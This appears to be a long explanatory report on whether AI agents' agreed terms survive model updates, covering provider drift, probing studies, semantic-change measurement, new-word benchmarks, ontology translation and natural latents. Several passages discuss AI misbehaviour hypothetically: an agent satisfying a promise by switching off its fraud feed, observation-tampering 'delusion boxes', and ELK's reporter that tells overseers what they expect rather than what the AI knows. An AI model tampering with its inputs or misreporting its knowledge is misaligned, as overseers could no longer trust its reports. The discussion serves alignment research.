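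Replacing a model changed more. DeepSeek's older model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor 33 points more often. Among funded founders, the gap in the amount shrank from €30,435 to €9,403. If the fund had promised its investors a gap of no more than €20,000 among funded founders, it would have broken that promise with the old model and kept it with the new one, even though the new model favoured elite founders far more when choosing whom to fund. Facchini measured the two DeepSeek models a year apart, so the differences could reflect the passage of time as well as the change of model. Only the two OpenAI models were run on the same day, and the difference in their elite premium was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

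### What providers promise about stability

Facchini distinguishes two ways a rented model can change while keeping the same name. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but changes how it runs, for example its infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. Both terms describe where a change comes from, so either kind of drift may follow any of the patterns of concept drift (sudden, gradual, incremental or recurring).

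Product drift usually happens on a known date. On 8 October 2026, for example, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash and announced the change in its changelog. Version drift is harder to detect. According to Facchini's review of provider documents, OpenAI says its infrastructure settings change a few times a year and can alter the output of an unchanged model. Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 back into service on 1 July 2026 with the same weights but a new safety filter. Facchini couldn't tell from outputs alone which type of drift had affected GPT-4.1. Outputs alone can't separate the two types in Sunkavalli's five pairs either, because all the models ran on one hosted platform.

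Accidents can have the same effect. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's report on faults in 2025 that misrouted up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests and put stray characters into some outputs. It also cites an early and well-known study in which the share of GPT-4's code that was directly executable fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Even without retraining, a change of filter or routing may change the escalations B receives.

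Facchini coded 43 passages from the public documents and terms of six firms, the five providers and Together AI, as they stood on 29 October 2026. Every contract reserved a right to change or discontinue the service, and none guaranteed that a model would stay the same or that the firm would announce changes. Promises about notice appeared only in documentation, which a provider can edit at any time. Anthropic's promise of 60 days' notice is in its documentation but not in its commercial terms. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice, although their policies state six. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in this case.

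Four providers offer pinned names for versions that they intend to keep fixed. Only Anthropic promises this without restrictions, though its promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. When a provider disclosed a replacement, it did so on a web page, not in the model's responses. One author did the coding, with help from a language model. Large customers may have negotiated better terms than the public ones.

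The business that runs A may not control when A is retrained. If it rents its model, it may have promised B something that a third company can change without asking either of them. It may also be unable to keep a pinned model as evidence of how A read the terms at signing. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights for as long as the company exists, but this helps B only if Anthropic will run the old model on request. Anchor cases are safer in this respect, because A and B can store the old verdicts themselves.

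### What changed inside the models

An update that changes a model's verdicts may have changed its concept of a high-risk payment, or only how it turns that concept into an answer. Researchers investigate this by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property of the text from those activations. If a probe can predict whether a statement is true, the activations contain that information, whatever the model answers. A crosscoder learns a single set of features from two models, which lets researchers see which features both models use and which belong to only one.

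Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used probes to compare six open-weight base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions post-trained to be assistants. One task was to judge whether a German text came from a person or an AI. Laubrock scored the answers with d′, which is 0 when a model performs at chance, positive when it tends to rank the two groups correctly, and negative when it tends to rank them the wrong way round.

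Probes separated human from AI texts well in every model. Probes that Laubrock trained on the base model also worked on the post-trained version, and vice versa, when they read the activations at the words of the text itself. There, using a probe on the other version lowered d′ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth of the network. At the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms, it lowered d′ by 0.7 to 1.9 on average in the upper third of the network. The d′ of the models' answers also fell after post-training, by 0.34 on average and in 14 of 18 comparisons. For Gemma 3 12B on textbook summaries, it fell from 1.64 to 0.68.

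Post-training can also bring a model's answers closer to what it represents. The base version of Apertus 1.5 tended to rank false negated statements above true ones, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" (d′ = −0.88), although a probe on the same model separated them perfectly. After post-training, the model's answers were nearly perfect and the probe's score was unchanged. If something similar happened to A, an update could change many verdicts because the new version's answers reflect a concept that the old version already had.

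The finding that the text's representation stays the same has limits and exceptions. Many of the probes already scored as high as the data allowed, so a small loss would not have shown. The transfer test was informative mainly for one set of texts, short chat messages. Laubrock also copied internal states from one version into the other to see which ones accounted for the change in the answers. From the middle of the network upwards, it was the states after the text. In the lower layers, the text's own states sometimes mattered. In Apertus, copying them into the base model accounted for between about a fifth and a half of the change in the judgements of textbook summaries. In OLMo 2, copying the states of a negated statement from a single layer transferred 82% of the improvement.

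A small amount of training data can change a model's answers. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, and in some runs added about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts. The added examples raised d′ on newspaper articles from −0.06 to 2.18. On chat messages they lowered it from 0.04 to −0.58, because the features that mark AI-written news do not mark AI-written chat in the same way. Probes at the words of the text still transferred between versions almost without loss. Similarly, training A on correctly labelled card payments might improve its judgement of card payments but distort its judgement of bank transfers.

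Laubrock compared stages in the training of one model, not successive releases. A new release may have different pretraining, so its concepts could change more than they did in these experiments. The experiments still show that two versions can represent a property in much the same way and judge it differently. A's reading of a term includes how it gets from the representation to a verdict. Even if a probe or crosscoder found the same "high-risk" feature in both versions of A, B would still have to compare their verdicts on actual payments to know whether A is keeping its promise.

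## How does word meaning change in human language, and do language models keep up?

When people start using a word differently, a model retrained on newer text may learn the new use. Linguists have used historical texts to look for the kinds of words that change fastest, and several benchmarks from 2026 test how well models know new words.

### Measuring a change of meaning

In the early 20th century "broadcast" referred to scattering seed, but from about 1920 it came to mean sending out a radio signal. "Awful" once meant majestic and now means very bad. A reader can trace such changes in dictionaries, as courts do with dictionaries of the period, but comparing thousands of words requires a numerical measure of how much each one has changed.

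Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, calculated such a number from the words that appear near each word, on the assumption that words with similar meanings have similar neighbours:

1. Split a collection of text by decade.
2. For each decade, train a program such as word2vec to give every word a vector (here a list of 300 numbers), so that words with similar neighbours get similar vectors.
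3. Rotate each decade's vectors to line up with the next decade's.
4. Measure how far each word's vector has turned.

Step 3 is necessary because training involves chance, so the axes of one decade's vectors don't correspond to those of the next. Without it, even a word whose use had stayed the same would seem to have moved. Orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds the rotation that brings the whole vocabulary as close together as possible:

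R(t) = argmin ‖Q·W(t) − W(t+1)‖, over all Q with QᵀQ = I

W(t) holds the vectors of every word in decade t, and the condition on Q allows only rotations and reflections. These leave the angles between words of the same decade unchanged. Step 4 then uses the cosine distance:

cos-dist(x, y) = 1 − (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine distance is 0 if two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Suppose word vectors had only two numbers, one for closeness to farming words and one for closeness to radio words. If the vector for "broadcast" went from (9, 1) to (1, 9), the cosine distance between the old and new vectors would be 1 − 18/82, or about 0.78.

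Hamilton and colleagues checked the method on 28 shifts that historians of language had already documented. On the largest English collection, word2vec got the direction of every shift right. They also checked the ten words it ranked as most changed in fiction between the 1900s and the 1990s, and judged that seven had really shifted in meaning. One was "wanting", which used to mean "lacking" and now mostly means "desiring". "Romance" was on the list only because some scanned books contained advertisements.

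### Two proposed laws

Hamilton and colleagues applied the method to six collections in English, French, German and Chinese. Most of them cover about two centuries, although the Chinese one starts in 1950. They fitted this relation:

Δ(w) ∝ f(w)^β_f × d(w)^β_d

Δ(w) is the cosine distance that word w moves from one decade to the next, f(w) is its frequency, and d(w) is a score for its polysemy (having several senses). Across the collections, the coefficient for frequency, β_f, ranged from −1.24 to −0.30, so frequent words changed more slowly. Hamilton and colleagues called this the law of conformity. The coefficient for polysemy, β_d, ranged from 0.08 to 0.53, so words with more senses changed faster at a given frequency, which they called the law of innovation. They took logarithms of the distances and rescaled them to a standard deviation of 1 before fitting, so a β_f of −0.30 means that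 log distance falls by 0.30 standard deviations for each unit increase in log frequency.

Dictionaries disagree about how many senses a word has, so the polysemy score instead measures how varied the words that appear near it are. "Mail" and "letter" both appear near "postage" and near each other, so "postage" gets a low score. The highest scores went to words like "yet", "even" and "still", which appear in many kinds of sentences but don't obviously have many senses.

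### A century in which nothing changed

If these laws held, parties to an agreement would have reason to worry about rare words and words with many senses. In *Outta Control*, Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017) tested whether the measurements could produce the same laws without any change of meaning. They took 10 million five-word snippets of English fiction for each year from 1900 to 1999 and grouped them by decade. As a control, they shuffled the snippets between decades. Each shuffled "decade" contains text from the whole century, so no word can change meaning from one to the next.

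The correlation between a word's frequency and its measured change was −0.748 in the real decades and −0.747 in the shuffled ones. The table gives the share of the variation in measured change that frequency and polysemy explained.

| Vectors | Explained by | Real decades | Shuffled decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed to 300 numbers | Frequency | 67% | 56% |
| Compressed to 300 numbers | Frequency and polysemy | 68% | 60% |
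| Uncompressed | Frequency | 8% | 0% |
| Uncompressed | Frequency and polysemy | 9% | 4% |

The cause is sampling noise. Two random samples of the same text give a word slightly different vectors, so the distance between them is never zero on average. For vectors of length 1, Dubossarsky and colleagues proved that the expected distance equals the total variance of the vector's entries:

E[cos-dist(x, y)] = Σ Var(xᵢ)

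A rare word's vector is learned from few occurrences, so it varies more and the word's meaning seems to have changed more. For vectors made of simple counts, they also proved that the expected distance between a word's vectors falls as the word's frequency rises and, under certain conditions, grows with its number of senses. Noise alone can therefore make both laws appear to hold. Compressing the vectors makes this worse because it distorts those of rare words more than those of common ones.

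Meanings do change, since words moved more on average across the real decades than across the shuffled ones. Word frequency still has a small effect, most clearly in the uncompressed vectors. For the law of innovation, adding polysemy explained only one more percentage point of the variation in the real decades, and Dubossarsky and colleagues concluded that it made no independent contribution. They also tested a third law, which says that typical members of a category (a robin among birds) change less than untypical ones. That effect was weaker than earlier work had reported but still present.

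Hamilton and colleagues had chosen word2vec for their laws partly to avoid the problem with compression, but Dubossarsky and colleagues got similar results with word2vec when they compared random samples from a single year. In the master's thesis *Word Embeddings*, Rettenmeier (2020) tried to remove the noise by training word2vec, GloVe and fastText 32 times each on every decade of a collection of American English and averaging the aligned vectors. With word2vec, frequency then explained 31% of the variation in real decades and none in a randomly mixed control. With GloVe it explained 62% in real decades and 25% in the control, and with fastText 35% and 8%. This makes the law of conformity more credible than it looked in 2017, though the support comes from one thesis on one collection. Rettenmeier didn't retest polysemy.

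The survey *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018) called the existence of laws of semantic change an open question. Researchers have since turned to models that give each occurrence of a word its own vector, as *Slangvolution* (2022) describes, so a river "bank" and a "bank" that takes deposits no longer share one. *ChronoLens* (2026) applies crosscoders, which can also compare versions of a model, to parliamentary records from 1803 to 2026. The resulting features had a correlation of 0.72 with independent linguistic statistics, compared with 0.29 for ordinary vectors. The study also found that similar amounts of change can go in different directions, which a single distance cannot show.

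### Every model's language has a date

A language model's vocabulary reflects the period of its training text, and the model does worse on text from other periods, a problem researchers call temporal misalignment. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) summarises the early work on it. In 2021 Lazaridou and colleagues found that language models did worse on text written after their training period, and that making them larger didn't fix this. In 2022 Luu and colleagues found that further training on newer text recovered only part of the loss.

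*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) finds that prediction error still grows with the number of years between training text and test text, and that it grows more when the training text is older than the test text. A deployed agent always faces this harder case, because the messages it reads are newer than its training text.

An update can also make a model use words in older senses. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) compares models trained on text up to successive dates, using a prediction task where terms such as "meme stocks" have meanings specific to their period. The model whose date matched the text did better than the average of the others, but its lead was smaller than in an earlier study without the same fine-tuning. The suggested reason is that all the models were fine-tuned on instructions from before 1999, which diluted what each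 had learned about its own period. If A's developer fine-tuned it on old case files, the new version might use words in older senses than the version it replaced.

### Do current models know new words?

*KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) collected 4,271 new Korean words and dated each by its earliest known use. The study tested 21 models, comparing each word's date with the model's training cutoff, the date its training text ends. In the main test, a model had to define a word in one sentence, and another company's model marked the answer. "Don't know" counted as wrong. In a sample of answers, the marking model and a human agreed 89% of the time on whether a definition was fully correct.

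On average, the 13 commercial models correctly defined 35% of the words from before their cutoff and 11% of the words from after it. They probably guessed many of the later words they got right from the words' parts, since they defined 19.5% of the most transparent new words and only 1.9% of the least transparent.

Five models that Kim and colleagues followed over time also did poorly on words from just before their cutoffs. Each defined only 13% to 30% of the words from its own cutoff year, because a new word appears in few texts at first. Among words from before the cutoff, accuracy rose by about 3.5 percentage points for each year of a word's age, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for how often the word appeared in their collection.

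The table compares two OpenAI models on words collected from the web. GPT-5's cutoff is September 2024 and GPT-5.6 Sol's is February 2026.

| Year of first known use | Words | GPT-5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 100 | 65% | 69% |
| 2021 | 59 | 58% | 64% |
| 2022 | 68 | 46% | 56% |
| 2023 | 72 | 35% | 56% |
| 2024 | 98 | 28% | 57% |
| 2025 | 183 | 23% | 42% |
| 2026 | 153 | 24% | 26% |

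GPT-5.6 Sol may be better than GPT-5 in general, but that wouldn't explain why it leads by only 4 points on words from 2020 and by 29 points on words from 2024. For at least 29% of the 2024 words, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a correct definition and GPT-5 did not. Both models do about equally poorly on words from 2026.

Models do much better with context. When they saw one sentence using the word, the commercial models' average rose to 52% for words from before the cutoff and 31% for words from after it. Web search raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 23% to 70% on 53 words from after its cutoff. In *KoNeoBench*, which covers 1,785 Korean words from news articles, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) also found that models wrote worse definitions for newer words, and that the decline was smaller when they had an example of the word in use.

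Both Korean benchmarks leave out old words with new senses, because it is hard to say when a new sense began. *CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) includes 850 of them in Chinese, such as the phrase for "fish farming", which now also means keeping several romantic prospects going. GPT-5.1 defined 55% of the 850 correctly. When it had to pick which of four sentences used the new sense, it was right 96% of the time. But the other three sentences all used the ordinary sense, so a model that knew only that sense could pick the one where it didn't fit. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare each word's date with the models' cutoffs, so their results don't show how much of the problem comes from senses being newer than the training data.

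### Two agents with cutoffs two years apart

Suppose A's model has a training cutoff of January 2026 and B's a cutoff of January 2024. In December 2026, A promises to escalate every payment connected with a type of scam that got its name in 2025. The name isn't in B's training data, so B has to guess its meaning from its parts or from the conversation. It is in A's training data, but probably not often. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5, with a cutoff of January 2026, defined 26% of the web-collected words from 2025, and GPT-4o, with a cutoff of October 2023, defined 3%. A and B may well be misreading the name in different ways when they agree. An update to B's model could then replace B's guess with the sense people use, and B would begin to object to escalations it had accepted for months.

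The evidence of risk is therefore clearest for recently coined terms. But nearly all of it comes from Korean and concerns definitions written without context, whereas an agreement gives some context and agents with web access can look a word up. None of these benchmarks tested whether two models would sort the same payments in the same way.

Models knew words better when they appeared more often in the text that Kim and colleagues collected. The law of conformity suggests that rare words also change meaning faster among people, though the effect may be small.

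The case against words with many senses is much weaker. The law of innovation predicts faster change for a word like "mule", which can mean an animal, a drug courier or someone who moves stolen money through their own account. But that law largely failed its control test, and none of the studies above has since provided good support for it. There is still a practical reason to be careful with such words, because an agent that doesn't know a new word may say so, whereas an agent that knows an old sense of "mule" may apply it without noticing a problem.

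Word vectors are also a poor guide to a term like "high-risk". They record which words appear near it, and these can change while the meaning stays the same. Hamilton and colleagues give the example of "male", which appeared more often in discussions of gender equality without changing its meaning. A word's meaning can also change with little effect on its vector. If banks began to call a payment high-risk at a 2% chance of fraud instead of 5%, the promise would cover many more payments. But the word would still appear beside "payment", "fraud" and "review", so its vector might hardly move.

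## Can an agent translate an old term into a new world model?

If the retrained A models only networks of accounts, it has to work out what "high-risk payment" corresponds to in its new world model before it can keep the promise. Some researchers have tried to build a translation between an old model and a new one. Others have asked which terms every adequate successor model must be able to express.

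### A goal about atoms in a model without atoms

To illustrate an ontological crisis, de Blanc describes an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In classical physics, the movement of atoms determines temperature, so a programmer can define the goal in terms of atoms. If a quantum model then replaces the classical one, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not include them. The agent can't tell which states of the new model satisfy its goal until something translates the goal.

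A programmer could avoid the problem by defining the goal on percepts, the signals that reach the agent's sensors, because these stay the same when the world model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc rejects the approach because designers care about what happens in the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. A promise defined on percepts has the same weakness. If A promised to escalate every payment that its fraud feed marks red, the promise would keep its meaning after any change of world model, but A could satisfy it by switching off the feed.

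Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, discusses a formal version of this worry, Ring and Orseau's "delusion box", which lets an agent alter its own observations. Ring and Orseau argued that several kinds of agent with goals defined on observations would choose to use it. Hibbard proposes that the agent first learn a model of its environment and then compute utility from the model's state. Since the designer can't know what the learned model will contain, the goal starts as a specification, such as a person's name, address and photograph, which the agent matches to something in its model. An agreement could likewise describe a high-risk payment, and each new version of A would match that description afresh. Hibbard accepts that a specification may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. The method also doesn't check that two versions have matched the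 description to the same thing.

### Mapping new states to old ones

De Blanc translates the old goal into the new model. Both models must have a finite number of hidden states. In each model, the table Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states when the agent takes action x, and the table S gives the probabilities of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

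The translation is a map φ from each new state to a probability distribution over old states. If U is the value the goal assigns to each old state, the value of a new state is the average of U weighted by those probabilities. De Blanc writes this as U∘φ.

To find φ, de Blanc also uses a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse, and looks for the pair that lets each model simulate the other best. For example, the agent can translate a new state into old states, use the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translate the result back. The outcome should be close to what the new model predicts directly. De Blanc measures closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence:

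D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) · log₂( P(i) / Q(i) )

This is 0 if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as Q gives less probability to outcomes that P expects. With D summed over the starting states, the best pair of maps minimises

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(S₁ ‖ S₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(S₀ ‖ S₁φ⁻¹)

The first two terms measure how well the old model simulates the new one, and the last two measure the reverse. The names of the states don't affect the result, so if the new model is just the old one with different labels, the best φ matches each state with its counterpart.

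### A corridor with one more cell than expected

In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and its sensors show whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting values. The runs ended at several different answers, and the best one gave the map in the first two columns below. The other columns apply this map to three possible instructions.

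| Cell in the new model | Old cells it maps to | "Stand at the right end" | "Stand in the second cell" | "Stand anywhere but the ends" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | second | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | second (0.503), third (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 | 0.999 |
| 4 | third | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | fourth | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The sensor readings are enough to match the ends of the corridor. Only the old first cell produces the "left end" reading, so a map that gave the old first cell a weight of just 0.9 for the new first cell would incur a penalty of 0.15 bits. The three cells in between produce the same reading, so only movement can distinguish them. The new second cell is one step from the left end, as the old second cell was. The new middle cell is two steps from both ends, unlike any old cell. It resembles the old second and third cells equally, so its weight is split almost evenly between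 them.

A promise to stand at the right end therefore translates with certainty, but a promise about the second cell covers the new middle cell with a weight of about one half. An agent that maximises expected utility can work with such a weight, but a party to an agreement needs to know whether it may stand there. If a delivery robot promised a shopkeeper to keep clear of the second cell because the shop's door opens onto it, whether the middle cell is off limits depends on where the door is, which neither model includes. Rounding at 0.5 would forbid the cell by a margin of 0.003, which probably comes from the search and not from the corridor.

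The last column of the table shows that where a term's boundary falls matters more than what the term is about. The extra middle cell causes no difficulty for "anywhere but the ends" because that term groups together the two old cells that the middle cell resembles.

De Blanc says that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point. That is fair for the old cells, since the second and third return to themselves about 85% of the time, but the new middle cell does so only 28% of the time. In the new model, a step left from the middle cell always leads to the second cell, whereas the translated old model assigns this a probability of 35% and assigns 51% to reaching the left end. Even a perfect search couldn't remove all such errors, because a four-cell corridor can't simulate a five-cell one exactly.

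De Blanc presents the method as ad hoc and as a first step on the problem. It works only for finite models, and the search becomes intractable for large ones. With a million states in each model, φ alone would have a trillion entries. The method also assumes that sensors, actions and the length of a time step stay the same. Retraining would usually leave A's sensors and actions unchanged, because its inputs and outputs are text. The search's multiple local optima would matter more in an agreement, because two parties running it separately could get different translations of the same promise.

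De Blanc also suggests that a programmer could define the goal in one simple model and have it translated into a family of possible models before switching the agent on. For an agreement, the parties would settle at signing how a term translates into each model A might later adopt, which works only if someone can list those models.

### Terms that any successor must contain

Two models can make the same predictions with very different internal parts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when an agent can be sure that its own concepts will still be expressible in another agent's model, without knowing what that model looks like. They describe concepts as latent variables, quantities that a model uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly. Take two parts of the observable world, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ. Their result uses three conditions:

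- Agreement on observables: both models give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

A latent is natural if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Suppose the models agree on observables and each agent's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂. Then, by the theorem, the first agent's latent is guaranteed to be a function of the second's, whichever latent the second uses, if and only if the first agent's latent is natural.

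The conditions are sufficient because they prevent the new model's latent from leaving two values of the old one possible. If two values were possible, X₁ would sometimes indicate one while X₂ indicated the other, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given the new latent. But by redundancy, X₁ and X₂ always indicate the same value, so the new latent must determine the old one.

They are necessary because the second agent could use X₁ itself as its latent. X₁ trivially mediates, since once it is known, learning it again adds no information about X₂. The first agent's latent must then be a function of X₁. The second agent could also use X₂, so the first agent's latent must be a function of X₂ as well, which is the redundancy condition.

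Temperature is the standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, any sizeable chunk gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, so temperature is redundant. Temperature also mediates, because the detailed states of distant chunks are almost independent given the temperature. This could let de Blanc's agent carry its goal into a new theory. If the goal refers to temperature rather than atoms, any later theory that makes the same predictions about separate chunks, and fully explains why they agree, must contain something equivalent to temperature.

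### How much error the guarantee allows

Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall by entropy. H(Λ | X) is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing X, in bits, and the result of a fair coin flip has 1 bit of uncertainty. If the old term's redundancy error is at most ε_red for each part of the world, and the new latent's mediation error is ε_med, then

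H(old term | new latent) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Their worked example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, and seeing the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, because the flips are independent once the bias is known. By the theorem, the bias therefore determines the first batch's majority to within about 0.12 bits.

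An agent could therefore translate "mostly heads" or "mostly tails" from an old model that tracks only the majority into a new model that tracks the bias. The majority isn't a natural latent, because two batches with mostly heads also tend to have similar numbers of heads, which the majority alone doesn't explain. But translation requires less than the full theorem does, only that the old term be redundant and the new model's latents mediate. Many agreed terms are yes-or-no categories like the majority, so this weaker requirement suits them.

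Most of the 0.058 bits comes from the roughly 6% of coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. For these coins, heads and tails are almost equally likely to be the majority, so the two batches often disagree. Agreed terms are also weakest in borderline cases, because those are the cases the parties will mostly argue about.

The high-risk payments example shows how quickly the guarantee weakens. Let X₁ be what A knows about the sender of a payment and X₂ what it knows about the recipient. Suppose a judge who knew only X₁, or only X₂, could pick out 40 of the 50 high-risk payments in the batch, with 10 wrong picks, and learn nothing more. The term starts with 0.29 bits of uncertainty, and knowing either X₁ or X₂ reduces that to 0.116 bits. Even if the new model mediates perfectly, the theorem guarantees only that no more than 0.23 bits remain. The translation might leave much less uncertainty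 than that, but the theorem can't show that it does.

Redundancy is demanding partly because it requires each part of the world to determine the term. A looser "stochastic" version requires only that once one part is known, the other adds almost no information about the term. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a 2025 post, presented a proof that whenever a looser latent exists, so does a strict one that is nearly as good, but readers Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw in it. In August 2026 Lorell published a replacement proof, written with language models and checked in the proof language Lean. It shows that some strict latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of the looser one. Others have since reduced the factor to 96, and Lorell's experiments suggest that the true value is about 2.

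With a factor of 96, a looser latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees that a strict one exists with an error of at most 0.96 bits. A yes-or-no term carries at most 1 bit, so this bound rules out almost nothing. A factor of 2 would lower the bound to 0.02 bits and make the result useful for agreements.

Agreed terms also tend to depend on one another, whereas a natural latent is a single variable. *Condensation* reviews a theory by Sam Eisenstat that has similar aims but scores a whole set of latent variables, one for each group of observations that share something. If two models both reach the best possible scores, each concept in one model, taken together with the broader concepts above it, is a function of the matching group in the other. That would suit a contract in which "high-risk" depends on "customer" and "customer" on "account".

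### When an update changes the predictions

The theorem assumes that both models predict the same observations, but developers often retrain a model to change its predictions. The assumption only has to hold for the two parts of the world that define the term. If A's update improves its forecasts of card fraud without changing its predictions about bank transfers, the theorem may still apply to terms about bank transfers.

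Nearly equal predictions are not enough to guarantee translation. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier post from the same line of work, gives a counterexample. A channel takes in a million random bits and outputs a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, which is small next to a million. But the first agent's natural latent is the entire million-bit message, while the second agent's is empty.

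Evidence can move an agent from one view to the other quickly. If the second agent saw the first 50 output bits match the input, it would consider both views equally likely, and another 50 matches would make it nearly certain which was right. A developer who checked only that the average difference between two versions' predictions was small could miss such a change.

A commenter on the post asked whether this is a flaw, since one decisive experiment can rightly change how scientists divide up a subject. Another participant doubted that models trained on slightly different data would differ in this way. The post proposes a partial repair that builds the latent by resampling the observations in a particular way. In the example, the two agents' latents still differ by about a million bits, but what a given value of the latent implies about the channel differs by only about 100 bits. A later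 addition proves a general bound for this method, though the bound gets worse as the number of variables grows.

One of the theory's developers has warned against applying it directly to language models. Wentworth and Lorell nonetheless cite signs that concepts tend to converge. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, and different neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives conditions that guarantee convergence, so a term that doesn't meet them may still survive an update.

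### Does "harmful" qualify?

Suppose A had promised to report every harmful message it handles. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes human values as depending on latent variables in people's world models rather than on the low-level state of the universe. "Harmful" is presumably one of these variables or a mixture of several. A physical injury leaves many traces, such as a medical record and a witness's account, either of which would often be enough to establish it. A humiliating remark may leave a trace only in the victim's memory, and the victim of a private data leak may never see any trace of it. Injury could come close to being a natural latent over records and testimony, but "harmful" as a whole probably isn't one over any fixed pair of observations.

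Terms translate better when they refer to facts that persist while everything around them changes. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, one component of a system stays the same over a long period while the rest gets thoroughly mixed. The stable component is an approximate natural latent between the system's initial and final states. "Payments from accounts that this person owns" is closer to this pattern than "harmful messages", because ownership usually lasts and links one month's records to the next.

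Value-laden terms pose a further difficulty, which appears even in an example chosen to avoid it. *Ontology identification*, an article on the forum LessWrong, imagines an agent that should turn as much matter as possible into diamond. Diamond seems easy to define as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. But if the agent's world model represents carbon atoms as basic objects and the agent then discovers nuclei, it has to redefine carbon. The obvious choice is any atom with six protons. However, carbon-14 also has six protons but two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, and the old definition did not specify a number of neutrons. The article calls this the utility rebinding problem.

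The same question arises for "person" once people know that minds depend on brain regions. Chimpanzees have similar regions with a smaller frontal cortex, so any definition of "person" in terms of those regions implies an answer about whether chimpanzees are persons. When a term that seemed all-or-nothing is redefined by its parts, the new definition decides cases that nobody had considered. In an agreement, the party that redefines the term decides those cases for both parties.

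An agent that can't translate its goal into a new world model may stop pursuing it in the actual world. The article describes a diamond-maximiser that can only believe in universes made of classical atoms. To explain quantum experiments, it concludes that it is probably in a simulation of quantum physics, run on a giant computer in a universe of classical atoms, and it then tries to make diamonds in that outer universe. Something similar could happen if A had made a promise about payments and its new model gave almost no probability to payments existing as separate things. A might then keep the promise only in the unlikely cases where payments did exist.

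The article says there is no candidate formula for rebinding, although de Blanc's map is arguably one for very small models. One partial remedy it discusses is for the agent to ask its programmers when it is unsure. But "programmer" is also a term, and an agent that no longer recognises carbon atoms might not recognise programmers defined in terms of them. A could more easily ask B, whom it can reach through an agreed channel.

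Alternatively, designers could restrict the agent to models that represent causes explicitly, so that "the thing that causes pictures of diamonds" would have a definite place in every model the agent could adopt. According to the article, these problems are likely to appear long before an AI discovers new physics, because finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds would have the same effect. Retraining can lead a model to such a representation.

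### Learning the translation from old verdicts

Even where a translation exists, someone has to find it. Wentworth and Lorell leave it to the agents to work out which words refer to which natural latents. The obvious method is to train the new A on cases where the old verdict is known. The Alignment Research Center studied a closely related problem and describes its core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

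*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. The AI may work out that a thief will tamper with a camera so that the picture looks fine after the diamond is gone. The owners want to add a "reporter" that answers questions about what the AI knows, and they train it on cases where people are sure of the answer.

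Ideally, the reporter is a direct translator, which converts the AI's concepts into human ones. If the AI's model records what is at each point in space, the translator can find the diamond's position and answer "inside the vault" or "inside a robber's pack". Training might instead produce a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from the video. The two give the same answers on every easy case, so training can't distinguish them. If the people who labelled the cases made mistakes, the simulator would score better, because it would copy their mistakes.

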